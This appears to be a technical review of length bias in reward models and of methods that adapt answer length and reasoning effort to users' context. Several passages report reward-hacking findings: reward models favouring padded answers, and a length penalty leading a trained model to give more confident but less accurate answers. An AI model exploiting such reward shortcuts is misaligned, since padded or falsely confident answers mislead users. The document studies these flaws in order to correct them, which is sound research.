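Two of the researchers then labelled each part of 500 responses from ten of the models. The core answer made up about 42 percent of the text. Additional helpful information made up about 21 percent, irrelevant text 18 percent, explanations 11.5 percent and conversational phrases such as "I hope that helps!" 5 percent, and the small remainder was repetition. On 50 responses that both labelled, their agreement was reasonable, with a score of 0.76 out of 1, but they often disagreed about what counted as repetition.

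The other 58 percent was not all waste. A student might value the explanations more than the core answer, and the researchers did not ask any users what they wanted. They also left out opinion questions because it is hard to say how short the answers could be. Much of the irrelevant text came from two model families, Llama 3 and Phi-3, which looks more like a failure to stop generating text than a learned preference for detail. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 42 percent figure may not apply to current assistants.

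It does show that these models could often have written less. Telling them to give only the minimal answer shortened responses by up to 88 percent, and the shorter responses matched the reference answers better. Cutting responses off early would have worked less well, because about 19 percent of them did not begin with the core answer.

### Length penalties

The simplest remedy is to subtract something for every token:

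adjusted score = score − λ × number of tokens

A larger λ increases the penalty for each token. Singhal and colleagues tried a version of this penalty on their three collections. On RLCD, it reduced the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated raters preferred these answers to the ordinary trained model's only 44 percent of the time. On the other two collections, training with the penalty did not raise the reward. Other changes to the training procedure, such as ignoring very long answers, also had mixed results. Even when these changes worked, the answers were still longer than before training.

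A length penalty can shorten answers as intended but also make them less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using a modern reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four training runs at each setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, which has trivia questions without answer options, fell from 56 to 41 percent, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 percent.

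Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Several features can raise a score without improving the answer, and when a penalty discourages one, training relies more on the others. A length penalty discourages phrases that express doubt because they add words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. For the engineer, a short answer that confidently names the wrong clock could be worse than a long one that admits uncertainty.

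Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels in the training runs without a penalty, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, the experiments used one small model and one reward model, so they show that substitution can happen but not how often it does. Substitution also didn't affect every feature measured. For example, the model's tendency to give in to users did not change significantly in the training runs. A length penalty might have been expected to make the model more agreeable, because in a separate set of answers to people who described their conflicts with others, responses that took the user's side tended to be shorter.

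### Separating length from quality

Other remedies are meant to remove the influence of length from the reward model itself. One is to balance the data so that, for every difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. When Singhal and colleagues did this for Stack, the trained assistant's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and the simulated raters preferred them 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, however, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between length and score barely changed.

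*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) creates new pairs of responses designed to separate the quality of the content from its verbosity. For example, a developer could pair the engineer's two-sentence diagnosis with a padded version and train the reward model not to score the padded one higher. This targets the shortcut more directly than balancing does, but the developer has to decide what counts as padding. That depends on the reader, since a student needs explanation that an engineer would skip.

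The separation is easier when there is a right answer to check against. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Lengthening the steps without changing their meaning raised the scores. The paper's correction trains a second model to predict the part of the score that comes from length, then subtracts that part and a fixed penalty per token. Labels that mark each step as right or wrong keep the main score tied to correctness. When the corrected reward model chose among 16 solutions by a large Llama model, average accuracy rose from 57.9 to 61.5 percent, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 440 to 258. A fixed penalty alone raised accuracy only to 58.2 percent.

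Developers can also train the assistant on shorter examples from the start. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) reports that a small model trained on concise, correct answers about images averaged about 30 tokens per response and was 69.1 percent accurate. A similar-sized model that reasons at length averaged 1,284 tokens and was 70.4 percent accurate. DatologyAI has an interest in this result because it developed the method for selecting the training data. The benchmark questions also had answers that could be marked right or wrong. A short default suits such questions, but accuracy doesn't measure whether a student would learn anything from a 30-token answer.

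### When the correction goes too far

Developers of newer reward models have chosen training data partly to reduce length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this had worked. They took a set of school mathematics problems and produced three answers to each: a wrong answer of about 184 words, a concise correct answer of about 171 words, and a verbose version of the correct answer of about 477 words. They then checked how often five reward models scored each correct answer above the wrong one.

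| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose correct answer, after Fein's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when they were similar in length, but did well when the correct answer was the longest. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose. A padded solution to a simple problem can reasonably score lower than a concise one, but not lower than a wrong answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the correct answer below a wrong one 44 percent of the time when the correct answer was verbose, compared with 19 percent when it was concise.

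The same four models still tended to score longer responses higher on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This is compatible with the apparent penalty for length in the mathematics test, where the extra words added nothing to a solution that was already complete. RewardBench2 covers many kinds of request, and longer responses may often be better there. Neither result shows whether the models reward length where people need it.

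Fein and colleagues' own correction changes the reward model's activations. They subtract the average activations for concise answers from those for verbose ones to get a direction that represents verbosity, then remove the component along that direction before the model computes its score. This narrowed the gap for all five models. It also raised accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent when the reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems.

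### Length-controlled win rates

Developers often compare assistants using model judges, which can favour long answers just as reward models do. An assistant may therefore rank higher because it writes more. Developers who choose between versions by these rankings will tend to keep the wordier one, even if they have removed length bias from the reward model.

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a model judge compares an assistant's answers with those of a reference model. In 2024, Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced a version that controls for length using a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes to the judge's choices. In simplified form,

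log-odds of winning = assistant's advantage + effect of the prompt + weight × difference in length

The regression estimates the weight from the judge's past choices. With the difference in length set to zero, it then predicts how often the assistant would win if both answers were equally long. Suppose an assistant wins 65 percent of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.62, and its longer answers contribute 0.40 of that. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.22 and the length-controlled win rate is about 55 percent.

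*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that this adjustment raised AlpacaEval's agreement with the Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. That is a good reason to prefer the adjusted figure, although Arena voters may also like long answers. The regression also doesn't account for why a longer answer won. If it won because it included a step the shorter one left out, the adjustment may remove credit the assistant deserved.

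A correction for length bias can work on average and still go wrong for individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that estimates the overall relationship between length and score and subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. This is plausibly because longer answers often go with questions that need them, so the overall trend overstates the bias in any one comparison.

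Lamparth and colleagues also proved that test scores on a fixed set of answers cannot always show whether a correction succeeded, went too far or shifted the bias to another feature. To find out, developers have to train an assistant with the corrected reward and then measure its answers, including their confidence and tendency to agree with the user. The researchers surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to show that a bias had gone without another replacing it.

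### Knowing when length is wanted

Suppose a correction worked perfectly. Among the sixty students and forty engineers, the long answer leads by 0.41 points only because more people want it. A penalty that cancels this lead makes the two scores equal, so an assistant that started out writing both answers equally often will keep doing so. About half the people then get the length they wanted, down from about 60 percent before the correction. A larger penalty gives nearly everyone the short answer, which suits only the forty engineers.

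Some of a long answer's lead may come from raters who mistake length for quality. If the long answer wins 60 percent of comparisons but only forty of the hundred people benefit from it, a length penalty that puts the short answer first helps more people than it harms. But the same 60 percent could also reflect a real need, so the developer needs other evidence of what people benefit from.

In both cases the correction changes the default for everyone who sends the same request. It can't make the long answer score higher for the student and lower for the engineer, because the score it adjusts doesn't depend on who is asking. The reward has to depend on the context to do that.

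## How can a model learn preferences that depend on context?

To score answers differently for the engineer and the student, a reward model needs a third input. Instead of r(request, response), it has to compute

r(request, context, response)

A model that takes context into account can score the short answer to "Why does my test fail?" higher during an outage and the long one higher in a programming course. But the developer needs to know the context behind each choice in the preference data, and Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that preference learning nearly always leaves some of it out. Researchers have tried to recover the missing context from people's earlier choices, their edits, their next messages and how whole conversations turn out.

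### Giving the reward model a user's past choices

An easy way to supply context is to add some of the user's earlier comparisons to the reward model's input, each labeled with the answer they chose. If a user has picked the shorter of two answers three times, the model should score the next short answer higher. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models do this. They swapped the labels so that each history described someone with the opposite taste, and 86 percent of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

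Some predictions should still hold after the swap, since nearly everyone prefers a right answer to a wrong one. Shared preferences can't explain the whole result, though, because the models clearly depended on the histories. On data from simulated users with conflicting priorities, adding the histories raised one model's training accuracy from 48 to 97 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models used shortcuts, such as recognising users by their earlier questions. Such a model could recognise the engineer without learning that the engineer likes short answers, and it would fail to predict a new user's preferences.

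Their remedy keeps a small set of weights for each user and adjusts them after every recorded choice:

new weights = old weights + η · v · (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here k is the model's internal representation of an answer, v is a direction linked to higher scores, and η sets the size of the step. Swapping the labels reverses the adjustment, so the model can no longer treat opposite histories alike. If a user has chosen short answers on many topics, the differences in topic should partly cancel out while the difference in length adds up. The method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier methods. It still can't distinguish a preference for short answers from a preference for something that tends to go with them, such as an informal tone, unless the user's choices happen to separate the two.

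### Recognising the context and applying it

A reward model can misjudge the context, or it can know the context and draw the wrong conclusion. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, proved that these two errors together set a limit on the total error. Let Δ(c) be the true advantage of the long answer over the short one in context c, and Δ̂ the model's estimate of it. If the model takes the context to be ĉ, then

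total error ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

Suppose an engineer asks a question during an outage, when the long answer is worth one point less than the short one. The model estimates this difference as −0.8 for an outage and +0.8 for coursework. If it recognises the outage, its error is 0.2. If it mistakes the engineer for a student, the error grows by 1.6 to 1.8, and it ranks the wrong answer higher. Mistaking the outage for a release deadline adds no error if the model's estimate is the same for both. An assistant therefore doesn't have to identify the situation exactly, as long as it can tell apart situations that call for different answers.

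To measure the first error alone, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write requests, each with two responses and two contexts. Each context was either an explicit criterion, such as a formal and technical tone, or a short story about the user's situation. The better response changed with the context, so a model that ignores the context scores about 50 percent.

GPT-4 Turbo chose the intended response 90 percent of the time when given explicit criteria, but only 75 percent of the time when given stories. The difference matters for length because a user's situation is often the only cue to how long an answer they want. A user who writes "customers cannot pay until the fix goes out" instead of "keep it to two sentences" leaves the assistant to work out the criterion. After training on about 10,000 of these paired examples and some ordinary preference data, a 7-billion-parameter reward model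 improved from 87 to 98.5 percent on criteria and from 75 to 96 percent on stories.

The contexts were easier than real ones, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote them to make the preference clear. Pitis and colleagues also tested the model on 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena. They had no record of the voters' situations, so they asked GPT-4 to guess a plausible context from the request and the two responses. These guesses raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2 to 78.1 percent. When GPT-4 could also see which response the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9 percent, but a context written with that knowledge may simply reveal the choice. The trained model could use a good description of the context, but getting one was harder.

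More detail makes a context easier to apply but harder to infer. At one extreme, the context could state which answer the user prefers. The model would then have nothing left to work out, but inferring that context would be as hard as writing the ideal answer. A general user profile is at the other extreme. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as five invented people would, then inferred a profile of each person from some of these choices. The trained model predicted 53 percent of the remaining choices with no profile, 64 percent with a profile inferred from two choices, 76 percent with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80 percent with the true profile. Real people are less consistent than a model following a profile, so inferring their profiles would probably take many more choices.

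### Inferring a hidden user variable

A reward model can also represent each person with a few numbers. In Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, everyone shares the same set of basic scores, and each person has their own weights on them:

r_user(request, response) = w₁φ₁(request, response) + w₂φ₂(request, response) + …

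One basic score might measure conciseness and another the quality of the explanation, though training determines what each one measures. Suppose a long answer scores two points lower than a short one for conciseness and two points higher for explanation. For a user with weights of 0.25 for conciseness and 0.75 for explanation, the long answer's combined score is 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 2 = 1 point higher. For a user with the opposite weights, it is one point lower.

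A one-point lead normally means a 73 percent chance that the user chooses the long answer. Lee and colleagues move the prediction closer to 50 percent when the basic scores disagree, and in this example their formula lowers it to about 66 percent. They also estimate how certain the weights are. Three consistent choices may point to the same taste as nineteen, but with less certainty.

The method grew out of *variational preference learning*, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced with the example of one group of users who want detailed answers and another who want concise ones. An encoder reads a few of a person's past comparisons and estimates a hidden variable z, which the reward model then uses as its context. Training maximises

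average log-probability of the person's choices given z − β × KL(estimate of z ‖ prior)

The first term rewards a z that helps to predict the person's choices. The KL term penalizes estimates of z that are far from a standard starting distribution, so the encoder learns to treat someone as unusual only when this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The developer needs several choices from each person and a record of who made them, but nobody has to label users as "concise" or "detailed".

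Poddar and colleagues tested this on simulated users who judged answers by either helpfulness or honesty, and kept only the comparisons on which these users disagreed. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 predicted the preferred answer 50 percent of the time, and one with the hidden variable did so 75 percent of the time. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative comparisons halved the number needed to learn what a user wanted. A developer who wants to learn what length users prefer could ask new users to compare a 40-word answer with a 400-word one instead of two of similar length.

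The hidden variable can also stop carrying information about the user. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder sometimes gave all users much the same z, and the reward model went back to scoring answers the same way for everyone. They detected this by reversing every choice a user had made, as Wang and colleagues did, and checking whether z changed. To fix it, they trained the encoder to give mirror-image values of z to a user and an imaginary user who made the opposite choices.

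Results are much better for simulated users than for real ones. On one collection of simulated users with very different tastes, Lee and colleagues' method predicted 95.3 percent of choices, compared with 90.4 percent for a pooled model. On PRISM, which has real users, it predicted 61.8 percent, compared with 60.1 percent for the pooled model and 59.2 percent for variational preference learning. PRISM is a difficult test because it has so few conversations per person. In Chen and colleagues' re-analysis, weights on text features learned from people's first ratings predicted only 54.8 percent of their later choices between two answers from the same model. Lee and colleagues' method did estimate its own uncertainty considerably better on PRISM, which would help an assistant decide how far to trust its inferences.

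Even if a person's weights are accurate, they stay the same on every occasion. Only the basic scores can change with the request, so the engineer who asks "Why does my test fail?" gets the same ranking at two in the morning as on a quiet afternoon. Lee and colleagues leave preferences that vary with the query or over time to future work. If people's taste for length varies as much between conversations as between individuals, as the PRISM data suggest, fixed weights will miss much of that variation.

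A written profile can state when each preference applies. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives a simulated "senior backend engineer" 43 preferences, each for a stated situation. For example, when giving a conclusion, the model should put the answer before the explanation. Many of the preferences belong to groups that can conflict, and words in the conversation help determine which one takes priority. Users can also read and correct written profiles. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes SynthesizeMe, a 2025 method in which a language model suggests explanations for a user's choices, writes a persona that fits them, and selects the most informative past examples. The explanations may be wrong, since choosing a short answer three times could mean that the user likes brevity or that the longer answers were poor.

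### Rewarding an acceptable range of lengths

The developer can also consider how long an answer to a given request should be, regardless of the user. A flat penalty per token is the same whether the request is for the name of a capital city or for a business plan. Newer methods instead compare answers to the same request.

In this kind of training, the model writes a group of answers to one request, and training encourages those that score above the group's average and discourages the rest. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) adjusts each score by the answer's length relative to the group:

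adjusted score = score / (1 + α × length / average length)

A complicated request raises the average answer length, so a long answer to it loses less of its score. But the adjustment can change which answers training encourages. Suppose a 300-word answer scores 0.80 and a 100-word answer scores 0.76. With α at 0.2, the adjusted scores are 0.62 and 0.69, so training discourages the better answer because it is longer.

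Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found that this adjustment reversed the direction of training for 11.7 percent of answers when scores were finely graded, compared with 0.3 percent when answers were only marked pass or fail. Their alternative uses quality alone to decide which answers to encourage. It then gives a bonus to answers that are above average in quality and shorter than the other good ones. If the group above also contained a 50-word answer that scored 0.30, the 100-word answer would get the bonus, the 300-word answer would keep its original credit, and the 50-word answer would get no bonus for being short. The bonus grows when the good answers are close in quality.

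With two open models, this reduced output by about 30 percent and kept 98 to 102 percent of the improvement from training on quality alone. The two rival methods kept 68 to 76 percent at similar lengths. But the token counts include the models' reasoning as well as their answers, so the answers themselves may not have been 30 percent shorter. A reward model supplied the quality scores, so any length bias it has will affect which answers count as good.

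None of these methods says in advance how long an answer should be. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ACE-RL*, do this for long pieces of writing. They took 32,000 requests from real conversations and had a large language model turn each one into a checklist of about five requirements, some stated by the user and some implied. The model then read the request and checklist and predicted a range of acceptable lengths. Training gives an answer full marks for length if it is within 20 percent of the target, and less as it moves further away:

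length reward = 1 if δ ≤ 0.2, otherwise e^(−0.5(δ − 0.2))

Here δ is the difference between the actual and target lengths, divided by the target. If the target is 600 words, an answer of 480 to 720 words gets the full reward for length, while one of 1,200 words gets 0.67. The final reward is the average of the length reward and the share of checklist items that the answer satisfies.

An answer can't be more than 100 percent too short, so even a one-word answer would keep about 0.67 of the length reward. ACE-RL therefore depends on the checklist to catch answers that leave too much out. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses a similar tolerance band to train models that imitate users, but penalizes responses more for being too short than for being too long. A developer could choose either approach for an assistant, depending on whether overly short or overly long answers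 harm users more.

On WritingBench, a benchmark of long writing tasks, training with ACE-RL raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 57 to 79 out of 100. Its score for meeting length requirements rose from 56 to 78, compared with 70 after training with a model judge's overall ratings. ACE-RL differed from the judge-based training in both its checklist and its length reward, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the length reward.

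Later work has developed the checklist more than the length target. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) prepares a rubric for each request before training, along with programs that check firm constraints, and adds a separate score for overall quality. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to look for any mistake or omission that would stop a set of instructions from working. In one example, instructions for selling a share of an apartment omit the required 30-day wait for the co-owners to respond, so they would not work even if their length were acceptable.

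ACE-RL would need changes before it could help with everyday questions. Chen and colleagues selected requests that seemed to need more than 2,000 words and predicted lengths in multiples of 100, which is too coarse to separate a one-line answer from a paragraph. The targets also come from a language model, so they may reflect the same biased preferences that the developer wants to correct. The three people who ask about the failing test would all get the same target. The developer could include the context when asking the model for the range, so that the engineer's target might be 40 words and the student's 300, but someone would have to check that those ranges suited real users.

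### Learning from edits

Users often edit an assistant's draft of an email or summary before using it. These edits are useful evidence about length because users make them for their own purposes, not to help a researcher. If someone cuts a 150-word email to 60 words, the assistant learns that the draft was too long and which words were worth keeping.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to train a model on records of such edits. The developer can train the model to write the 60-word version directly, use the two versions as a preference pair in which the edited one is preferred, or train the model to minimise how much users edit its answers. A pair made by deletion differs only in the deleted text, so a reward model is more likely to learn that the extra 90 words were the problem than it would be from two separately written answers. However, the developer has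 to allow for differences between the people who made the edits and those who will use the trained model.

An earlier approach did not change the model's weights. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) proposed a setting called PRELUDE, in which users' edits reflect preferences that they never state and that may depend on what they are working on. In each round, the assistant writes a draft and the user edits it. The aim is to keep the total amount of editing low over many rounds.

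Their algorithm, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe the preference behind the user's edit, such as "prefers brief, direct emails to colleagues". It stores this description with the document that prompted it. When a new task arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier tasks, combines their descriptions, and adds the result to the assistant's instructions. Suppose that after the first email, the assistant writes a 70-word draft and the user deletes ten words. The user has then cut 90 + 10 = 100 words across the two emails, compared with 180 if the second draft had also been 150 words long and needed 90 words cut. The user may still want detailed summaries of research papers, and CIPHER can store that preference separately.

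CIPHER did better than the alternatives on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user, and Gao and colleagues left tests with people to future work. The 2026 experiments also used simulated users. A simulated user edits every draft according to its preferences, but a person in a hurry may send an email unedited even if it is twice as long as they would like.

Edits also reveal unwanted words more reliably than missing depth. Deleting 90 words takes a few seconds, but writing 90 new ones takes minutes, so counting them equally underestimates the work of fixing a draft that is too short. The difference is greater when the user asked a question. A student can't add a missing explanation of time zones to an answer, because they asked in order to learn it. Edits are therefore most informative when users know what the finished text should contain.

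### Learning from the next message

In most conversations, users respond to an answer by sending another message rather than editing the answer. A request for a shorter version, a rephrased question and a thank-you all contain some information about the previous answer, and assistants receive far more of these messages than formal ratings.

*WildFeedback* (2024) turned these reactions into preference data. A language model finds messages in which users express satisfaction or dissatisfaction, infers what they wanted, and writes a better response to pair with the one that disappointed them. If a user replies "that's far too long, what do I change?", a version with the line to change is marked as preferred over the original explanation.

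If training used only the fact that the user was dissatisfied, it would discourage the whole answer, including the correct diagnosis, although the user objected only to its length. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used two large collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, to test whether a model improves when training takes account of what users wanted as well as whether they were pleased. The extra information helped on MTBench, which has short questions written by researchers, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

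Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn a lot about users from these messages, but that the messages are noisy training data. Such messages are also ambiguous about the length a user wants. "Can you explain that again?" may mean that the answer was too brief, or that it was so long the user couldn't follow it. A rephrased question may correct the user's own mistake rather than respond to a flaw in the answer. "Thanks!" may express satisfaction, politeness or a wish to end the conversation.

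*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a more recent method that doesn't sort messages into categories. The model reassesses each word of its answer after seeing the user's reply, and training makes the word more or less likely accordingly. If the user replies "just tell me what to change", a digression about testing in general should look like a mistake, but the corrected line should still look right. The method also handles irrelevant messages sensibly. When a user asked for an email about a project and then asked "What is 27*4?", the adjustments were close to zero throughout the answer.

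A user's reply can also help identify which steps in a longer task deserve credit for the result. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) treats each user message as noisy evidence about the steps just before it, and combines this with a check on whether the assistant completed the task. This improved average results for models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Most of the gain came from telecom support, where simulated users gave plenty of feedback, and performance fell in some other areas. The final check limits the harm from misleading reactions, but many requests about length have no such check because no program can confirm, for example, that a student has understood an explanation.

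### Why silence is ambiguous

Users don't comment on the length of most answers, and many answers get no reply at all. The engineer may leave because two sentences were enough to fix the test, and the student because the same two sentences made no sense. Someone else may find the line they need in the middle of a page and ignore the rest, or stop reading because a colleague interrupts them.

Users who say nothing about an answer's length may still be unhappy with it. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 600 are the right length, 300 are too long and 100 are too short. Users ask for a shorter answer after 5 percent of those that are too long, since they can usually skim them. They ask for more after 30 percent of those that are too short, since they otherwise won't get what they need. The assistant then gets 15 requests for shorter answers and 30 for longer ones. If it learns only from these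 requests, it will infer that its answers are more often too short, although three times as many are too long.

The other 955 answers get no reaction, and 600 of them are the right length. Silence therefore raises the estimated chance that an answer is the right length only slightly, from 60 to 63 percent. A developer who counted silence as approval would add 285 overlong answers to the examples of good behaviour. Ignoring silence, as the self-assessment method effectively does with unrelated messages, avoids this mistake, but the assistant then learns only from the minority of users who react.

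Other evidence can help the assistant interpret a user's silence. If the assistant can see that the engineer applied the change and the test passed, the short answer was probably sufficient. If the student returns the next day with the same question, the short answer probably wasn't enough. An answer that was too long rarely produces such evidence, because the user still gets what they needed and loses only time.

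### Counting the whole conversation

A short answer can save reading now but cost another exchange later. An ordinary reward model can't account for this, because it scores each answer on its own. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by what is likely to happen after it:

score of a reply = average of R(the whole conversation), over likely continuations

To estimate the average, a user simulator continues the conversation several times from each candidate reply, and R scores each complete conversation according to the user's goal. The developer therefore needs realistic simulated users and a way to measure success, but nobody has to specify how long each reply should be.

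Suppose R subtracts 0.002 points for every word the user reads and 0.3 points for every extra exchange. A 400-word explanation of the failing test costs 0.80. A 40-word answer costs 0.08, but users who need the rest have to ask for it and read another 360 words, which costs 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.02. If 40 percent of them need it, the short answer costs 0.08 + 0.4 × 1.02 = 0.49 on average, so it is better. If 90 percent need it, the cost is 1.00 and the long answer is better. The two are equal at about 71 percent, or more generally when

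share who need more = reading cost of the rest / (reading cost of the rest + cost of another exchange)

The more trouble it is to ask again, the lower this share becomes, and the more often the assistant should give the full answer at once. This is a reason to write more for some users that doesn't depend on a general preference for long answers. The share can also depend on context, since far more students than engineers will want the explanation.

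Averages over simulated conversations don't show which reply was responsible for the result. If a tutoring session ends well after five turns, the first short answer may have prompted a useful question or wasted a turn. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a model to divide the final result into a reward for each turn. These rewards are steadier than rewards for individual tokens, which matters because users respond unpredictably. In tests on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical recommendations, training with them worked better than existing methods.

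The results depend on how realistic the simulated users are. In the example, everyone who needs more asks for it. If a third of them would leave instead, the calculation makes the short answer look better than it is, because it includes no penalty for people who leave without the explanation. Simulated users who read every word also make the long answer look worse than it is, since real users skip sections they don't need. The penalties of 0.002 and 0.3 are also guesses, and a different ratio would favour a different length. Someone dealing with an outage might prefer reading 100 extra words to having another exchange, while someone chatting on a train might enjoy the exchange.

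### What each method can learn about length

| Method | What it can learn about length | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with a description of the context | The same request needs different lengths in different situations | Situations the available information doesn't reveal |
| Hidden user variable | A person's lasting taste for long or short answers | Changes from one occasion to the next |
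| Acceptable range for each request | Roughly how much text a task needs | Differences between people who send the same request |
| Edits | Which parts of a draft the user would remove | Explanations the user needed but could not write |
| Next message | Whether a particular answer was too long or too short | Users who say nothing |
| Whole conversation | Whether a longer answer saves a later question | Behaviour the simulated users get wrong |

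A description of the context comes closest to what the three people with the failing test need, because it can distinguish an emergency from a quiet afternoon for the same engineer. It also needs the scarcest data, since most records of people's choices don't include their situation, and the Chatbot Arena results suggest that guessing it afterwards adds little. Edits, replies and whole conversations are easier to collect, and they often come with earlier messages that reveal the situation. A developer could use them to find out which lengths worked, and then train a reward model that takes the context as an input.

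Edits and replies are probably biased in opposite directions, so combining them requires some care. Users can easily delete surplus words but often can't supply missing information, so edits will tend to favour shorter answers. In conversation, users have to ask for missing information but can skip what they don't need, so replies will tend to favour longer answers. Adding the two signals would cancel these biases only by luck. The developer first needs to know how often people react to each kind of mistake, which means asking some of the users who didn't react.

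## How does the same inference apply to effort?

An assistant that has worked out how long its answer should be still has to decide how much work to do before giving it. Hard problems usually take more reasoning to get right, but the user may not want that much. Someone about to walk into a meeting may want only a rough figure for how long it would take to move a company's records to a new system, even though the question is hard. Converting a child's dose of medicine from milligrams to millilitres is easy, but a misplaced decimal point could be dangerous, so the assistant should double-check its answer.

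### Needed effort and wanted effort

The failing test shows how far the effort a problem needs can differ from the effort a user wants. Suppose an assistant that takes a quick look at the code gets the diagnosis wrong 10 percent of the time. Longer reasoning would lower the error rate to 2 percent but use 48,000 more tokens, which takes eight minutes at 100 tokens per second. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the extra reasoning would cost $1.92. It is worth doing if

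reduction in error rate × loss from a wrong answer > cost of tokens + cost of waiting

Suppose a wrong diagnosis would waste $5 worth of the student's time, but cost the engineer or the reviewer $1,000. Waiting costs the student 10 cents a minute. It costs the reviewer $1 a minute, because the reviewer can do other work in the meantime. It costs the engineer $100 a minute, because customers cannot pay during the outage.

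| | Saving from fewer errors | Cost of tokens and waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | $0.40 | $2.72 | Quick look |
| Engineer | $80 | $801.92 | Quick look |
| Reviewer | $80 | $9.92 | Longer reasoning |

The problem is equally hard in all three cases, so a system that sets effort by difficulty alone would spend the same effort on each. The engineer and the reviewer also stand to lose the same amount from a wrong answer, and differ only in how long they can wait. The engineer's answer still needs some checking. If running the test once with the changed line takes ten seconds and halves the chance of an error, it costs about $17 in waiting and saves $50 on average.

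Developers pay for each token, but subscribers to a chat service usually pay a flat fee, so the company pays the $1.92 and has a reason to prefer the quick look.

### Settings and adaptive reasoning

Many developers control effort with a setting. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", depending on the model. It suggests no reasoning for voice and classification, low effort for customer support, and medium for most work. It reserves "xhigh", the level below "max", for jobs such as security reviews, and only where the developer's own tests show that the benefit justifies the delay and expense.

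This advice accounts for urgency and stakes as well as difficulty. But the developer usually chooses one level for a whole product or type of task, before any user has asked anything. A coding assistant set to medium effort would start at that level for both the engineer and the reviewer.

Models also adjust their reasoning within an effort level. According to OpenAI, its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, and may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* says that Claude similarly evaluates the complexity of a request and decides whether reasoning would improve the answer. At low effort, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at high effort it almost always reasons.

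Both descriptions are about the difficulty of the problem. A model that followed them strictly would reason very little about the child's medicine, because the arithmetic is simple. It might still check its answer because of the danger, but neither company describes this as part of the method.

A user's wording can influence the decision too. According to the mid-2026 version of Anthropic's guide, adding "Please think hard before responding" encourages reasoning, while "Answer directly without deliberating" suppresses it. By November 2026, the second kind of request had become less effective. In Anthropic's tests, it did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, although it had usually worked on the previous version. Anthropic tells developers to delete such lines and lower the effort setting instead.

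This makes effort easier for developers to control but less responsive to the user. Fable 5.2 uses high effort by default, so a user who writes "just answer" may still have to wait. If an outright request doesn't stop the reasoning, mentioning an outage probably won't either, though Anthropic does not report testing this.

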